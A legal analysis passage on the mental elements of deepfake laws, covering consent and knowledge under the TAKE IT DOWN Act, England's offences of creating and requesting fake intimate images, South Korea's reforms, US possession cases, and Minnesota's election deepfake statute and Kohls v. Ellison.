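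### What the publisher must know about consent

Congress did not specify a mental element for the lack of consent, and the text supports more than one reading. Prosecutors could argue for strict liability because "knowingly" stands next to "publish", while consent appears in a separate list after the word "if". In the neighbouring offence on real images, Congress required that the publisher "knew or reasonably should have known" that the person expected privacy, so it could have written something similar for fakes.

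Defendants have the better argument. Miers assumes that "knowingly" extends to the lack of consent, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Ruan v. United States* (2022) supports her. *Ruan* concerned doctors convicted under a statute that forbids people to knowingly dispense certain drugs "except as authorized". The Court held that prosecutors had to prove the doctors knew their prescriptions were unauthorised, because authorisation separates lawful prescribing from drug dealing. Consent similarly separates innocent from wrongful sharing of intimate images. *Elonis*, the case about violent Facebook posts, could support a lower standard of recklessness, since it allows judges to read into a statute only the minimum fault needed.

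For the maker of a fake, it hardly matters whether the law requires knowledge or recklessness about consent. Congress defined consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization". A man who makes a nude of a colleague and posts it without asking her knows that she gave no such authorisation, even if he assumes that she wouldn't mind. He also cannot rely on her having agreed to the making of the image, or having sent it to someone else, because under the Act neither counts as consent to publish it.

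The choice matters for people who reshare the picture. Someone who receives it from a stranger can't know whether the woman authorised it. If the Act requires knowledge that she didn't consent, he is innocent unless he deliberately avoided finding out. If it requires recklessness, he is guilty when he saw a serious risk that she hadn't agreed. If it requires no mental state about consent, he is guilty whenever his post harms her, however careful he was. The constitutional doubts about strict liability for speech are strongest in his case, which is another reason to expect courts to reject that reading.

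### Images of minors

When the person shown is under eighteen, Congress required that the publisher intend either to abuse, harass or humiliate the minor or to gratify someone's sexual desire. It removed the conditions on consent, public exposure, public concern and harm.

Miers objects that Congress left these purposes undefined. She says a hostile prosecutor might describe a family's bathtub photo with a mocking caption as meant to humiliate, though she expects the First Amendment to protect the family. Her example also suggests why Congress wanted a purpose requirement. Parents publish innocent pictures of naked babies, and a baby can't consent, so a rule based on consent would make those parents criminals. The Law Commission addressed this problem by recommending that the base offence exclude ordinary family pictures of young children.

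That reasoning applies to real photographs, but Congress used the same wording for fakes, where it makes much less sense because families do not normally generate realistic nudes of their children. For fakes of minors, the purpose requirement mainly benefits teenagers who say they meant no harm. A consent rule with an exception for family photographs, as in English law, would protect parents without giving those teenagers that defence.

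### What sharers say they want

Advocates for victims say that a purpose requirement misses most of the people who share these images. These advocates include the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (an American campaign group), Mary Anne Franks (a law professor who works with it) and McGlynn in Britain. In their view, the wrong is the breach of sexual privacy, and a law that requires intent to harass treats it as a different offence.

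The figures they rely on come largely from a survey that the Initiative ran. For *2017 Nationwide Online Study of Nonconsensual Porn Victimization and Perpetration*, Eaton, Jacobs and Ruvalcaba (2017) recruited 3,044 American adults through Facebook advertisements between November 2016 and March 2017, using quotas to match each state's share of the population. Answering anonymously, 159 people (5.2%) said they had at some point knowingly shared a sexually explicit image or video of someone without that person's consent. The rate was 7.4% among men and 3.4% among women.

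Those 159 people could tick more than one reason:

| Reason | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Just sharing with friends, no intention to hurt | 126 | 79% |
| Another reason, such as fun | 25 | 16% |
| Upset with the person for a reason other than a break-up | 17 | 11% |
| It felt good | 11 | 7% |
| Likes, comments or shares online | 6 | 4% |
| Upset about a break-up | 1 | 0.6% |
| To ruin the person's life | 1 | 0.6% |
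| Money, extortion, sex, or keeping a partner | 0 | 0% |

Only 12% of sharers said they were upset with the person or wanted to harm them. Taken at face value, this means a law that requires a purpose to harm would miss nearly nine in ten sharers.

The true share of malicious sharers is probably higher. People seldom confess to cruelty, even anonymously, and the most popular answer allowed them to deny it. Extortionists are also unlikely to answer an unpaid Facebook survey. Eaton and colleagues warned against generalising beyond their sample, which was 82% white and excluded anyone without a Facebook account. The survey also asked about real images rather than deepfakes. It does not support the claim that many people share for money, although the operators of commercial deepfake sites presumably do.

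Other studies that Eaton and McGlynn reviewed found different motives depending on where the researchers looked. Men who posted on MyEx.com, a revenge site for pictures of former partners, justified their posts by citing infidelity or stolen money. A study of 77 busy websites found that users mostly sought sexual gratification or wanted to prove their masculinity to one another. Together, the studies suggest that a substantial proportion of people who share real intimate images have no provable wish to hurt anyone.

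A comparison of two surveys suggests that a motive clause can exclude many cases. In 2016 another team asked a nationally representative sample of 3,002 internet users whether anyone had posted, or threatened to post, nude pictures of them "to harm or embarrass you". About 4% said yes. When Eaton and colleagues asked about sharing and threats without mentioning any motive, 12.8% said yes. The samples differed, so the wording can't explain the whole gap, but it may explain part of it, because victims may often not know why someone shared their picture.

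The survey also asked the 159 sharers what might have stopped them. The most common answer was having to register as a sex offender, at 60%, and 55% chose the prospect of prison. A minor state offence would have stopped 45%, while 42% chose taking more time to think and 13% said nothing would have stopped them. People are poor judges of what would have changed their behaviour, and it is easy to say in hindsight that a threat they never faced would have worked. But if the answers are at all reliable, they favour a law based on consent, because most of these people said they intended no harm and a law limited to harassers would not have applied to them.

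How they shared the images can affect whether the sharing counts as "publishing". The most common method was a text message, which 45% had used, and 38 people had shown the image in person. The English offence covers both. The TAKE IT DOWN Act may not cover a text to one friend, and it can't cover showing someone a picture on a phone, because it requires the use of an online service.

### News, art and careless forwarding

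Civil-liberties groups want a purpose requirement because a rule based on consent can catch people who have good reasons to share images. Booksellers and publishers, represented by the American Civil Liberties Union, challenged Arizona's original law on this ground before legislators added a requirement of intent to harm. Bethany Austin, for example, sent relatives the other woman's pictures to explain her break-up, and she might well have avoided conviction if Illinois had required malice.

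For news and satire, though, a purpose requirement protects the wrong people. A satirist who makes a realistic sexual video of a president very likely means to humiliate him, so a law against intentional humiliation would cover the satirist but not a man who sells fakes of actresses for profit. An exception for matters of public concern protects political work regardless of its maker's intent. Congress included one in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but Miers considers it too vague to rely on and notes that the Act has no express exception for news, art or parody. She fears that prosecutors allied with the president would use the law against protest art. President Trump said that he would use the bill for himself, which some people took as a reference to a fake video of him kissing Elon Musk's feet. The criminal offence would not cover that video because it isn't an intimate image. A realistic nude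 of a politician is a harder case, and a clear statutory exception for political commentary would be better than leaving the question to each prosecutor.

The law also handles careless forwarding better without a purpose requirement. A legislature can protect a person who passes on a picture without realising that the woman objects by requiring knowledge of, or recklessness about, her lack of consent. It can still punish a man who knows she objects and shares the picture for fun.

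The best argument for a purpose requirement is that it limits the reach of criminal law. If 5% of adults have shared a real image without consent, a consent rule exposes a great many people to prosecution, and the police will choose which of them to pursue. Eaton and McGlynn favour a consent rule but acknowledge this danger, noting that American and British prisons already hold disproportionate numbers of men from minority groups and that Uganda has used laws against women that were meant to protect them. A graded law like England's reduces the danger by keeping sentences low for people without a harmful purpose, but they still get a criminal record.

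### Recklessness about consent

Australia's federal parliament adopted a standard between Virginia's and England's in 2024. Under its Criminal Code, it is an offence to send sexual material of an adult over a phone or internet service if the sender knows that the person shown does not consent or is "reckless as to whether the other person consents". The Code defines recklessness as awareness of a substantial risk that it is unjustifiable to take. The offence requires no further purpose and applies whether the material is real or fake. The maximum sentence is six years, or seven if the sender also made or altered the material, compared with six months for the English base offence.

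The four laws treat people who share a fake nude of an adult woman as follows:

| Sharer | Virginia | England | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to harass her | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knows she hasn't agreed, posts it for a laugh | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty if it harms her | Guilty |
| Suspects she hasn't agreed, forwards it anyway | Not guilty | Guilty | Unsettled, and only if it harms her | Guilty |
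| Forwards it without thinking about her consent | Not guilty | Guilty | Unsettled, and only if it harms her | Not guilty |

English and Australian law differ only in how they treat someone who forwards a fake intimate image without thinking about consent. English law punishes that person, which gives people a reason to stop and think, and many people in the 2017 survey said this would have helped. Australian law does not, so its heavy sentences apply only to people who knew there was a risk that the person shown had not consented.

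The European Union's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to make it a crime, by June 2027, to publish intimate images or sexual deepfakes without consent. The publication must be intentional and "likely to cause serious harm", but it need not be meant to cause distress. Under the American Act, liability can depend on whether the woman happens to find the picture, while the directive's test is the same either way. The duty covers only material made accessible to the public and, for fakes, only material that makes someone appear to engage in sexually explicit activity. States may go further, but they could comply without covering a simple fake nude.

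In the United States, the DEFIANCE Act would bring the recklessness standard into federal civil law, and victims would not have to prove malice. It would apply to people who make or share a fake, who request and receive one, or who keep one intending to share it. A victim could sue for up to ten years after discovering the image or turning eighteen, whichever is later, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks where members of Congress stand on the bill.

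The digital-rights group Fight for the Future praises the bill in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* as specific enough to keep online speech safe from censorship. Its support weakens the argument that protecting free speech requires proof of malice, but the group was endorsing a right to sue, and it might want more protection for speech where the penalty is prison.

The Senate passed the bill unanimously, but by early December the House had not voted on it. CBS News reported that Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol in November to press for a vote. If the House does not vote before this Congress ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

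## Making a fake intimate image without sharing it

The sharing offences all punish an act that involves other people, such as posting a picture or showing it to someone on a phone. A man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop has shown it to no one, and he has sent her no message that a court could examine for signs of malice. Making the image takes seconds with a nudification tool, and she may never learn of it unless his partner opens the laptop or police search it for another reason.

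People who want to criminalise making these images, even when they are never shared, give two main reasons. Campaigners quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* argue that the existence of such an image is enough to make the person shown feel vulnerable and violated. The image may also leak, through a stolen phone or after a quarrel, and nobody can then retrieve it. Opponents reply that a woman who never learns of an image can't be distressed by it, and that a man's private use of it resembles a sexual fantasy or a pencil drawing. Police would also have to search private devices to enforce the law. The Law Commission's 2022 report did not recommend an offence of making an image without sharing it.

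The risk that the image will leak is the stronger reason to prohibit making it, because that risk exists whether or not the woman depicted ever finds out about the image. It also explains why a law might cover realistic fakes but not drawings, since nobody will mistake a drawing for evidence of what she did.

Requiring a purpose of causing distress is poorly suited to this conduct, because a man who hopes that a woman never sees the picture is not trying to upset her with it. Requiring a purpose of sexual gratification would cover many more makers, but not a student who wanted a laugh or a user who was curious about what the tool would do.

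### From purpose to consent in England

In April 2024 the UK's Conservative government announced that it would punish people who made sexually explicit deepfakes without consent, even if they did not intend to share them. The penalty would be an unlimited fine, according to The Star's *UK to criminalise the creation of intimate deepfake images* (2024). The plan lapsed when the government called a general election. Charlotte Owen, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, then introduced her own bill, based on consent.

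In early 2025 the new Labour government proposed a clause on making these images, as an amendment to a bill mostly about data. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* sets out two offences. One required an intention to cause the person depicted "alarm, distress or humiliation", and the other required the maker to act for their own or someone else's sexual gratification. Unlike the law on sharing, the clause had no base offence for people with neither purpose, so a court that was not sure the maker had one of them would have had to acquit.

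Owen and her supporters argued that the lack of consent made the act wrong, whatever the maker's reason. The government gave way, and on 5 February 2025 the minister Lord Ponsonby moved a new version that covered anyone who made an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent or a reasonable belief that the person had consented, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025).

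The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which became law in June 2025, added section 66E to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Under that section, a person is guilty if he "intentionally creates a purported intimate image of another person", she does not consent, and he does not reasonably believe that she does. The image has to look like a photograph or film of an adult. Consent can be general, so a performer who licenses her likeness for such pictures need not approve each one. Retouching a genuine nude is not an offence if the result shows nothing more intimate than the original.

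A defendant has a defence if he proves that he had a "reasonable excuse", which Parliament did not define. A researcher who checks whether an image tool blocks requests for fake intimate images might have one, although he could usually test it with volunteers. Owen questioned whether this defence was needed, and Parliament required ministers to review it and report within two years of the offence taking effect.

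Only magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crimes, can try the offence. Prosecutors normally have six months from the date of a minor offence to bring a case, but here they have up to three years, provided they act within six months of having enough evidence. So if a woman finds a picture a year after a man made it, prosecutors can still charge him. The court can also treat the laptop that holds the image as property used in the crime and take it away from him.

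Parliament has since applied similar reasoning to genuine pictures. The law firm Kingsley Napley explains that the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers taking a screenshot of an intimate image that the sender had set to disappear.

### Is a prompt a request?

Section 66F makes it a separate offence to ask for a fake intimate image of someone who has not agreed to the request. Accepting an offer counts as a request. The offence applies "regardless of whether the purported intimate image is created" and wherever the person asked is. A man who orders a fake intimate image of his neighbour from an overseas seller is guilty even if the seller never makes it.

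This second offence could matter where a chatbot makes the image. The law firm Mills & Reeve asked whether the user or the software had created the sexualised images that users obtained from Grok, the AI tool on X. It suggested that section 66F might apply to a user even if section 66E did not.

That fallback has a weakness, because the Act defines a request as one directed to a person or made available to people, and a chatbot is not a person. Prosecutors could argue that the user was addressing the company that runs the chatbot, since English statutes normally treat companies as persons. That argument fails if the user ran the software on his own computer.

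The better view is that the user creates the image, much as someone who presses a shutter creates a photograph. English courts have held that "making" an indecent photograph of a child includes downloading one. The user must still have meant to produce an intimate image, so someone who asks for a beach portrait and unexpectedly gets a nude has not intentionally created one.

### The first months of enforcement

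Ministers took more than seven months after the Act became law to bring the offences into force. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) attributes the eventual move to the controversy over Grok. In *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, a letter of 15 January 2026, the minister Alex Davies-Jones told a parliamentary committee that she had signed the necessary regulations that day. The offences took effect on 6 February and do not apply to earlier conduct, so a person who used Grok to make such an image in January and kept it to himself did not commit them.

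The main obstacle in the Grok cases has been identifying who was responsible. Felicity (2026), in *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice*, reported that by September police had failed to identify or prosecute suspects in several cases. Officers had trouble tracing anonymous users, getting information from X and pursuing suspects overseas. A consent test can't help when police have no suspect to question. Images that never leave the maker's device will be even harder to detect.

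A London court jailed a 32-year-old engineer for two years and four months in September. He had taken thousands of photographs of women and children and used AI to turn some into sexual images. Madata.GR's *Ποινή φυλάκισης σε παιδόφιλο στην Αγγλία που χρησιμοποιούσε AI για σεξουαλικές εικόνες* (2026) describes the offences he admitted as involving images of child sexual abuse, which carry much longer sentences than fakes of adults. His case is therefore a poor guide to how courts will treat someone who makes fakes only of adults.

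### South Korea drops the purpose of distribution

Under South Korean law, making sexual deepfakes was a crime only if prosecutors could prove that the maker intended to distribute them, and the maximum sentence was five years. In September 2024, after many women said they had been targeted, the National Assembly removed the intent requirement and raised the maximum to seven years "regardless of the intention", according to The Star's *South Korea to criminalise watching or possessing sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024).

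The same amendment made it a crime to possess, buy, store or watch such material. The maximum penalty is three years in prison or a 30 million won fine (about $22,600). England has no equivalent offence for people who view fakes of adults, and its maximum sentence for making one is a fourteenth of South Korea's.

A committee of the Assembly added "knowingly" to the new possession offence to protect people who came across such files by accident, but the full Assembly took the word out. The offence still does not impose strict liability, because South Korea's Criminal Act generally excuses people who were unaware of the facts that make their conduct a crime. However, defence lawyers could have used the word to demand more proof.

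Police had handled more than 800 deepfake sex-crime cases in 2024 by late September, compared with 156 in all of 2021, the first year with figures. Easier tools probably caused much of the increase, but the publicity must also have led more victims to report. Over the full year of 2024, police arrested 682 suspects, 548 of them (80%) teenagers. These figures cover distribution as well as making, so they do not measure how many suspects kept the pictures to themselves.

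The government presented the reform partly as a message to those teenagers. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials* reported an official warning that many offenders did not realise how serious the crime was and that authorities must never overlook acts committed out of "mere curiosity". The government also promised leniency to people who admitted their offences, according to The Star's *South Korea permits undercover investigations of digital sex crimes targeting adults* (2024).

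Making a sexual deepfake is also an offence in the Netherlands, several Australian states, Texas and Florida, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly. The maximum sentences range from one year in Texas and the Netherlands to five in Florida. Australia's federal law treats making the image only as an aggravating factor in the offence of sending it.

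### Private possession in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers people who publish a fake intimate image or threaten to, so someone who makes a fake nude of an adult and keeps it does not break that law. States that punish making such images face a constitutional difficulty, because the First Amendment gives some protection to what people keep at home.

The protection for private possession comes from *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). Georgia convicted a man of possessing obscene films that police found in his house. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a state may ban the sale of obscene material but may not protect a person's mind by punishing him for having it at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Court refused to extend this protection to sexual photographs of real children, because Ohio was trying to protect the children, not the viewer. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*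 (2002) it struck down a ban on computer-generated images that involved no real child, partly because the ban was not limited to obscene images.

A federal appeals court applied these rulings to generative AI in August 2026. Prosecutors say that Steven Anderegg used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of young children, and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a minor. They conceded that the images showed no actual child.

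The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Wisconsin, Illinois and Indiana, upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, in an opinion reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The government had argued that abusers use such images to groom children, and that investigators can no longer tell them from photographs of real abuse. The judges replied that the Supreme Court had rejected the same arguments in 2002 and that they had to follow that decision, despite "some misgivings" now that the technology has advanced so far. Two of the three judges wrote separately to ask the Supreme Court for guidance.

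The narrow ruling leaves the other three charges in place. Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* describes another appeal court upholding a conviction for receiving obscene anime images of children. But the line between making and possessing is awkward when a person generates a picture at home, because the file he possesses is one he made seconds earlier. Anderegg could argue that a right to keep the picture means little without a right to make it. Prosecutors could answer that *Stanley* concerned only possession.

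A fake nude of a real adult differs from Anderegg's images in ways that help both the state and the defendant. The state can argue that it is protecting an identifiable person, as Ohio was protecting children. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in 2002, observing that altered pictures of real children "implicate the interests of real children" and leaving the ban on them in place. But the photographs in *Osborne* recorded actual abuse, which a fake does not. Many fake nudes are also not obscene, because American law limits obscenity to patently offensive depictions of sexual conduct. For those images, a state could not rely on the rule that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity.

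An American legislature could reduce the constitutional risk by punishing only people who make a fake in order to distribute it. South Korea dropped that requirement so that prosecutors would no longer have to prove intent to distribute.

### Who makes them, and why

There is little survey evidence on people who make these images. In 2024 Rebecca Umbach and colleagues published a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, in which 1.8% admitted some form of abuse involving deepfake pornography and 2.2% said they had been victims. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a later paper on the same survey, explains that respondents could decline to answer any question about what they had done, so the true rate of abuse is probably higher. The survey also dates from mid-2023, when the tools were harder to use. Some people in countries with specific laws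 also admitted to abuse, but a single survey can't show how many others those laws had deterred.

The American child-protection group Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in late 2024. About 2% said they had made a fake nude of someone, and about 6% said they had been the subject of one. Some makers probably targeted several people, and others probably denied making any. The 2% is only about two dozen people, too few to support firm conclusions about motive.

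In late 2024, South Korea's education ministry asked 2,145 secondary-school pupils why such fakes occur. They could choose more than one answer, and 55% chose "for fun", 49% sexual curiosity and 44% dislike of the victim. The answers are opinions about other people's motives, and pupils may be repeating the excuse they hear most often. Still, an offence limited to intent to cause distress or obtain sexual gratification would not cover anyone who really acted only for fun. Nearly nine in ten of the pupils knew such fakes were a crime, which suggests that ignorance of the law is a smaller part of the problem than the government's warning implied.

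### The teenager's case

Suppose an eighteen-year-old makes a fake nude of a classmate the same age "as a joke" and keeps it on his phone without showing anyone. He knows she hasn't agreed to it.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| England, first government draft | Not guilty, unless he meant to distress her or acted for sexual gratification |
| England now | Guilty |
| South Korea before the 2024 amendment | Not guilty, because he did not plan to distribute it |
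| South Korea now | Guilty |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Not guilty, because he published nothing |
| DEFIANCE Act (US civil bill) | Liable if he knew she was likely to be harmed, or was reckless about it |

Under the DEFIANCE Act, a man who made a fake intimate image of a woman without sharing it could argue that he saw no risk of harm because he was sure she would never find out. If that argument failed, he could owe her $150,000.

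The law can differ if the maker and the person pictured are both fifteen. England's new offence applies only where the person in the picture looks like an adult. If she looks younger, the older law on indecent images of children applies, which covers realistic fakes as "pseudo-photographs". It requires no malicious or sexual purpose and carries up to ten years in prison, twenty times the maximum under the new offence. A youth court would give a schoolboy a far lighter sentence, but he would still face a much more serious charge than a man who makes a fake nude of an adult colleague.

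American federal law on child pornography also covers altered pictures that appear to show an identifiable minor in sexual conduct, even if no one shares them. A plain nude may not qualify, so making a fake nude of a minor could be a serious federal crime or no federal crime at all, depending on the pose the software generated.

Most legal systems keep the same mental element for young offenders and deal with them through rules about age. South Korea does not impose criminal punishment on children under fourteen, though a family court can order measures such as counselling or a stay in a juvenile institution. Of the 682 people arrested in 2024, 104 were in that group. In England criminal responsibility begins at ten, but police can record an offence and close the case if formal action would not be in the public interest. They introduced that option mainly for teenagers who exchange pictures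 of themselves, and it is less suitable when one pupil has targeted another.

Diversion of this kind protects teenagers better than a purpose requirement would. A purpose requirement would protect adults equally, whereas police deciding on diversion can consider a boy's age and whether he deleted the picture when confronted. The drawback is that different police forces may treat the same conduct differently. Several American states reduced that problem for consensual sexting by writing education programmes or lighter penalties for minors into their statutes, and legislatures could do the same for fakes.

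Courts can also take youth and motive into account at sentencing. William Yeates was eighteen when he turned an Adelaide schoolgirl's graduation photo into pornography, which appeared on several X accounts. Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026) reported that he pleaded guilty to creating or altering sexual material without consent and to using an online service in a harassing or offensive way. According to IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026), he was the first person sentenced under Australia's federal deepfake law, and the judge found "no malicious motive". He was sentenced to two years and three months but avoided immediate prison under a release order. Under a law like Virginia's, which requires malice, the same finding could have led to an acquittal.

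## Election deepfakes: knowing it is fake and meaning to sway voters

Laws on fake nudes can depend on consent, because the depicted person's refusal is reason enough to forbid one. A consent rule for election deepfakes would let candidates block political satire, since they rarely agree to videos that mock them. Legislators have therefore relied mostly on what the sharer knew about the fake and how they wanted it to affect the vote.

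### Minnesota's statute, part by part

Minnesota's law, section 609.771 of the state's statutes, uses both tests. Under the current text, in Minnesota Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, a person who disseminates a recording or image commits a crime if:

- It is "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows someone's real speech or conduct, when that person did no such thing. The maker must have relied mainly on technology, so a human impressionist's act doesn't count.
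- The sharer knows that it is a deepfake, or recklessly disregards whether it is.
- The person shown has not consented.
- The sharer intends "to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election".
- The sharing happens in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or once absentee voting has opened for a primary or general election.

A first offender usually faces up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a repeat offender up to five years in prison. A state or local candidate who breaks the law also forfeits the nomination or office.

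The mental element in Minnesota's law used to be easier to prove. The 2023 version, preserved in Minnesota Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election* (2023), covered anyone who "knows or reasonably should know" that the item is a deepfake, which is a negligence standard. The legislature replaced that standard with reckless disregard for crimes committed from 1 July 2024, as AGORA's *Minnesota House Bill 4772* sets out. The change is easy to miss because the federal appeals court that considered the law in February 2026 quoted the 2023 wording and wrote that the 2024 amendments had altered only the timing and the penalties.

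In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court set recklessness as the minimum for lies about public officials, so the amendment removed an obvious constitutional weakness. The old "reasonably should know" standard was also puzzling, because an item counts as a deepfake only if it would fool a reasonable person. The standard could therefore have applied only where something outside the video, such as a label on the original post or news coverage, showed that it was fake.

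The definition may also help satirists. The sharer must know, or recklessly disregard, that the item is a deepfake, and an item must be realistic to count as one. A man who thinks his video is too absurd for anyone to believe could therefore argue that he doesn't know it is a deepfake as the statute defines it, even though he made it. *Counterman* supports this argument, because it required proof that a speaker saw the risk that others would take his words as a threat. A prosecutor would answer that the sharer need only know, or recklessly disregard, that the footage is not authentic. The appeals court did not address the point.

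### An aim that most political speakers share

Almost everyone who posts about an election wants to influence it. Dawn O'Brien, who posts about politics on Instagram and Facebook, challenged Hawaii's deepfake law. She wanted to share AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs with slogans such as "Satire and parody require labels", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She accepted that she either intended the images to turn voters against him or was reckless about that risk. Someone who puts a campaign sign on their lawn also intends to sway voters. A jury could easily find that intention, but it would not show whether the speaker was dishonest.

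The people an intent-to-influence clause excuses are not obviously the least harmful. The clause may excuse a man who runs a page of fake candidate videos for advertising money, since he may not care who wins, while a volunteer who shares one of his videos to help a candidate meets the intent requirement.

Elon Musk's company X also sued over the Minnesota law. In July 2025 the trial judge, Laura Provinzino, put its constitutional claims on hold but let it argue that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects online platforms from liability for what users post, as Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reported. In December she ruled that X lacked standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute, to make that argument. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her finding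 that X had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes "with the specific intent to injure a candidate". The company's lawyer had admitted this at the hearing, and Provinzino described X as "agnostic" about why its users post them. X amended its complaint, and the attorney general asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the company still faced no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. A platform that carries a deepfake without caring about its politics is therefore less exposed to prosecution under the statute than a user who reposts it out of conviction.

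An intent to deceive would be a better test of dishonesty. Texas used this test in 2019, when it defined a deepfake video as one created with that intent. The test separates a parodist, who doesn't want to fool anyone, from a person who forges a candidate's confession. But the Texas definition depends on the maker's intent when creating the video, so it would not cover a parody that someone later stripped of its label and passed off as genuine.

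Minnesota's law does not require an intent to deceive, so it relies on its knowledge requirement and its realism test. The knowledge requirement protects people who were fooled by the fake, and the realism test protects obvious jokes. Neither protects a person who shares a convincing fake believing that others will get the joke, unless the courts accept the satirist's reading of the definition.

### One parody, three posts

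On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement on YouTube in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris said things she had never said. Kohls labelled the video "PARODY" and included a disclaimer about digital editing, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Kohls v. Ellison* (Colloton, 2026). Elon Musk shared it on X without indicating that it was a parody or made with AI. Mary Franson, a member of the Minnesota legislature, then shared Musk's post, also without a label. Users reposted the video more than 240,000 times. The date fell within the period that Minnesota's deepfake law now covers, because the Democratic convention was less than four weeks away.

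The table shows which people in this chain each mental element would cover, assuming that everyone hoped to affect the election, that Harris did not consent, and that an unlabelled copy would fool a reasonable viewer. The last column adds a follower who took Musk's post for a real Harris advertisement and shared it.

| Standard | Kohls, with a label | Musk and Franson, without one | A follower who believed it |
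|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to deceive | Not liable | Liable only if they wanted viewers to believe it | Not liable |
| Knowledge that it is fake | Not liable, if the label counts | Liable if they knew | Not liable |
| Recklessness (Minnesota now) | Not liable, if the label counts | Liable if they knew or saw a serious risk | Not liable |
| Negligence (Minnesota in 2023) | Not liable, if the label counts | Liable if they knew or ought to have known | Liable if he ignored obvious clues outside the video |
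| No mental element | Not liable, if the label counts | Liable | Liable |

Kohls made the fake, but under most standards he is the least likely of the three to be liable, provided that his label counts. Under a knowledge or recklessness standard, the two resharers' liability depends largely on what they knew, which is easier to establish for Franson. She told the court that she made a practice of sharing videos of real politicians "for comedic or satirical effect". That explanation would defeat a charge that required an intent to deceive, but it could help a prosecutor under Minnesota's standard, because someone who shares a video as this kind of satire usually knows that it isn't genuine.

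### *Kohls v. Ellison*

Kohls and Franson sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in September 2024, claiming that section 609.771 violated the First Amendment. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, ruled against both plaintiffs in February 2026 without deciding the First Amendment question.

Kohls's lawsuit failed for lack of standing. People who challenge a criminal law before being charged under it must show a credible threat of prosecution. Chief Judge Colloton reasoned that Kohls faced no such threat because his labels made clear that the videos should not be taken as fact, so they were not deepfakes under the statute. That reasoning helps other satirists who label their videos.

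Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), a public-interest law firm, asked the full court to rehear the case. They objected that the word "parody" appeared in the title and not in the video, and that the statute depends on how realistic a video is and has no exception for accompanying labels. The objection matters in practice because a title is easily lost when someone downloads and reposts a video. The court denied the request.

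Franson did have standing. The state argued that nobody would believe the video even without a label, but its own expert had testified that users often can't tell whether deepfakes are real. The judges also cited evidence that Governor Gavin Newsom of California and Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had thought the video realistic, but that evidence is weaker than it sounds. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024) describes Newsom calling Musk's post misleading and Klobuchar claiming that it broke X's rules on deceptive media. Both were worried that other people would believe the video, which does not show that anyone did.

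Franson lost because she had delayed. She asked for an emergency order sixteen months after the legislature passed the law, which she had voted for. She replied that the legislature had amended the law in 2024, but the judges answered that the amendments had changed only timing and penalties. They were wrong, because the amendments had also changed the mental element from negligence to recklessness. Correcting the error would not have helped her much, though, since that change made the law narrower. The constitutional question returned to Provinzino's court, which was holding the case for possible coordination with X's case.

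### Three states lose on the merits

Federal trial judges elsewhere have reached the free-speech question, and in California, Hawaii and Montana the state lost.

| Law | What the sharer must know or intend | Effect of a label | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | Knows the content is false, or recklessly disregards the truth | Permits satire and candidates' fakes of themselves | Unconstitutional, August 2025 |
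| Hawaii, Act 191 | Reckless about harming a candidate or changing votes | Permits the fake | Unconstitutional, January 2026 |
| Montana, SB 25 | Intends to injure a reputation or otherwise deceive a voter | Permits the fake | Probably unconstitutional, September 2026 |
| Minnesota, section 609.771 | Knows or is reckless that it is a deepfake, and intends to affect the election | Takes a parody outside the law | None on free speech |

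California's AB 2839 had the strictest mental element about falsity, but a federal court still struck it down. The legislature passed the law after the outcry over Kohls's Harris video, and Kohls sued the day the governor signed it. Judge John Mendez provisionally blocked it in October 2024. The First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that Mendez seemed "very skeptical about attempts to restrict even knowing falsehoods in election campaigns". Mendez's final ruling, *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), showed the same skepticism.

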